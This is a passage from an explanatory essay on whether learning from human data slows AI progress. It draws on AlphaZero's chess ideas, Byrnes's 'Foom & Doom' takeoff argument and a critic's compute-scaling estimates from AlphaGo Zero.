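Together the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging but weak evidence of learning, because there were few positions, the later ones may have been easier, and there was no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The players sometimes considered AlphaZero's move and then rejected it. Schut and colleagues suspect they did so because they were more used to existing strategies.

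The examples show the kinds of ideas that a human prior can exclude. Chess players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety. In one position, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn that sheltered its own king, to gain space and open lines of attack. One grandmaster called the idea "not natural" after studying it. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero applies ideas more flexibly than humans do because it never learned human players' rules. They acknowledge other possible reasons, including its greater capacity for calculation and its assumption that its opponent will play perfectly.

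Machine discoveries can also improve the human data that later models learn from. A network trained to imitate professional Go players of 2021 would learn from better moves than AlphaGo's networks did, and some of those moves would come indirectly from self-play.

### Does learning from people slow progress?

A separate dispute is over how quickly AI will go from ordinary to exceptional human ability. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a new kind of AI, with a learning algorithm more like the brain's, to replace language models. He thinks that once it produces its first impressive results, it will need at most about 30 person-years of further research to far exceed human ability in nearly every field. By his account, AI 2027, a widely discussed forecast, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

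In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes compares the new kind of AI with AlphaZero, which had to learn from scratch. Imitation makes a language model useful early, while it is still far from superhuman. A system that has to work everything out for itself might look useless for much longer, and by the time it could compete with people, it would already have most of what it needed to surpass them.

One critic replied that developers could train even a brain-like system partly on human data, and would probably do so because it would give useful results sooner. Progress would then be more gradual.

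Byrnes doubts that imitation would help such a system. If Alice hears Bob make a strange remark, she may ask him what he means, but a language model trained on the remark becomes more likely to repeat it. He thinks a reflex to repeat what she hears would interfere with Alice's learning. The ability to predict what Bob would say would help her, because she could use it without adopting his opinion. The critic answered that people do learn by imitation, and that language models trained on ordinary code improve at many other tasks.

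They also disagreed about what to conclude from the history of Go programs. Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and his new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. The critic pointed out that Go programs had taken many years to pass through the human range, and that Byrnes's comparison implied a transition of a year or two with vast computing resources rather than a sudden breakthrough on a single computer.

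The critic also used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much computing power it might take to cross the range of human ability. In one training run, it went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best player to above the best in about 25 hours, which less than tripled the computing power used. The critic estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power would raise ability by 2 to 4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely players' abilities vary. Going from a skilled amateur to far above the best human, a gap of about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. But the critic expected that in practice, when AI systems match top humans, each tenfold increase would add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same gap would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

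Another participant suggested that even a system that did not imitate people might slow down near human level. It could learn quickly from people while they had something to teach it, but would then have to make its own discoveries. The participant added that the human range might just be wide.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post on LessWrong, considers whether human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along. If so, AI that learns from human culture from the start might also advance more gradually. According to the post, the answer depends on whether a simple change could make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but one commenter thought the post had settled on that test too quickly.

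A system that spends longer in the human range does not necessarily take longer to pass the best humans. Suppose a system trained without human data is useless for 20 months and passes the best humans in month 24, while one that starts from human data reaches amateur level in month 2 and also passes the best humans in month 24. The second spends 22 months in the human range and the first at most four, but human data has not delayed the second. To establish that human data causes a delay, researchers would have to show that a system starting from it passes the best humans later than an otherwise similar system without it.

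Recent results in mathematics suggest that progress need not slow for long near human level. Ten months after language models scored below the best students at the 2025 Olympiad, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Developers had improved their methods and used more computing power in those ten months. Progress could still slow in fields where results can't be checked as reliably as in mathematics.
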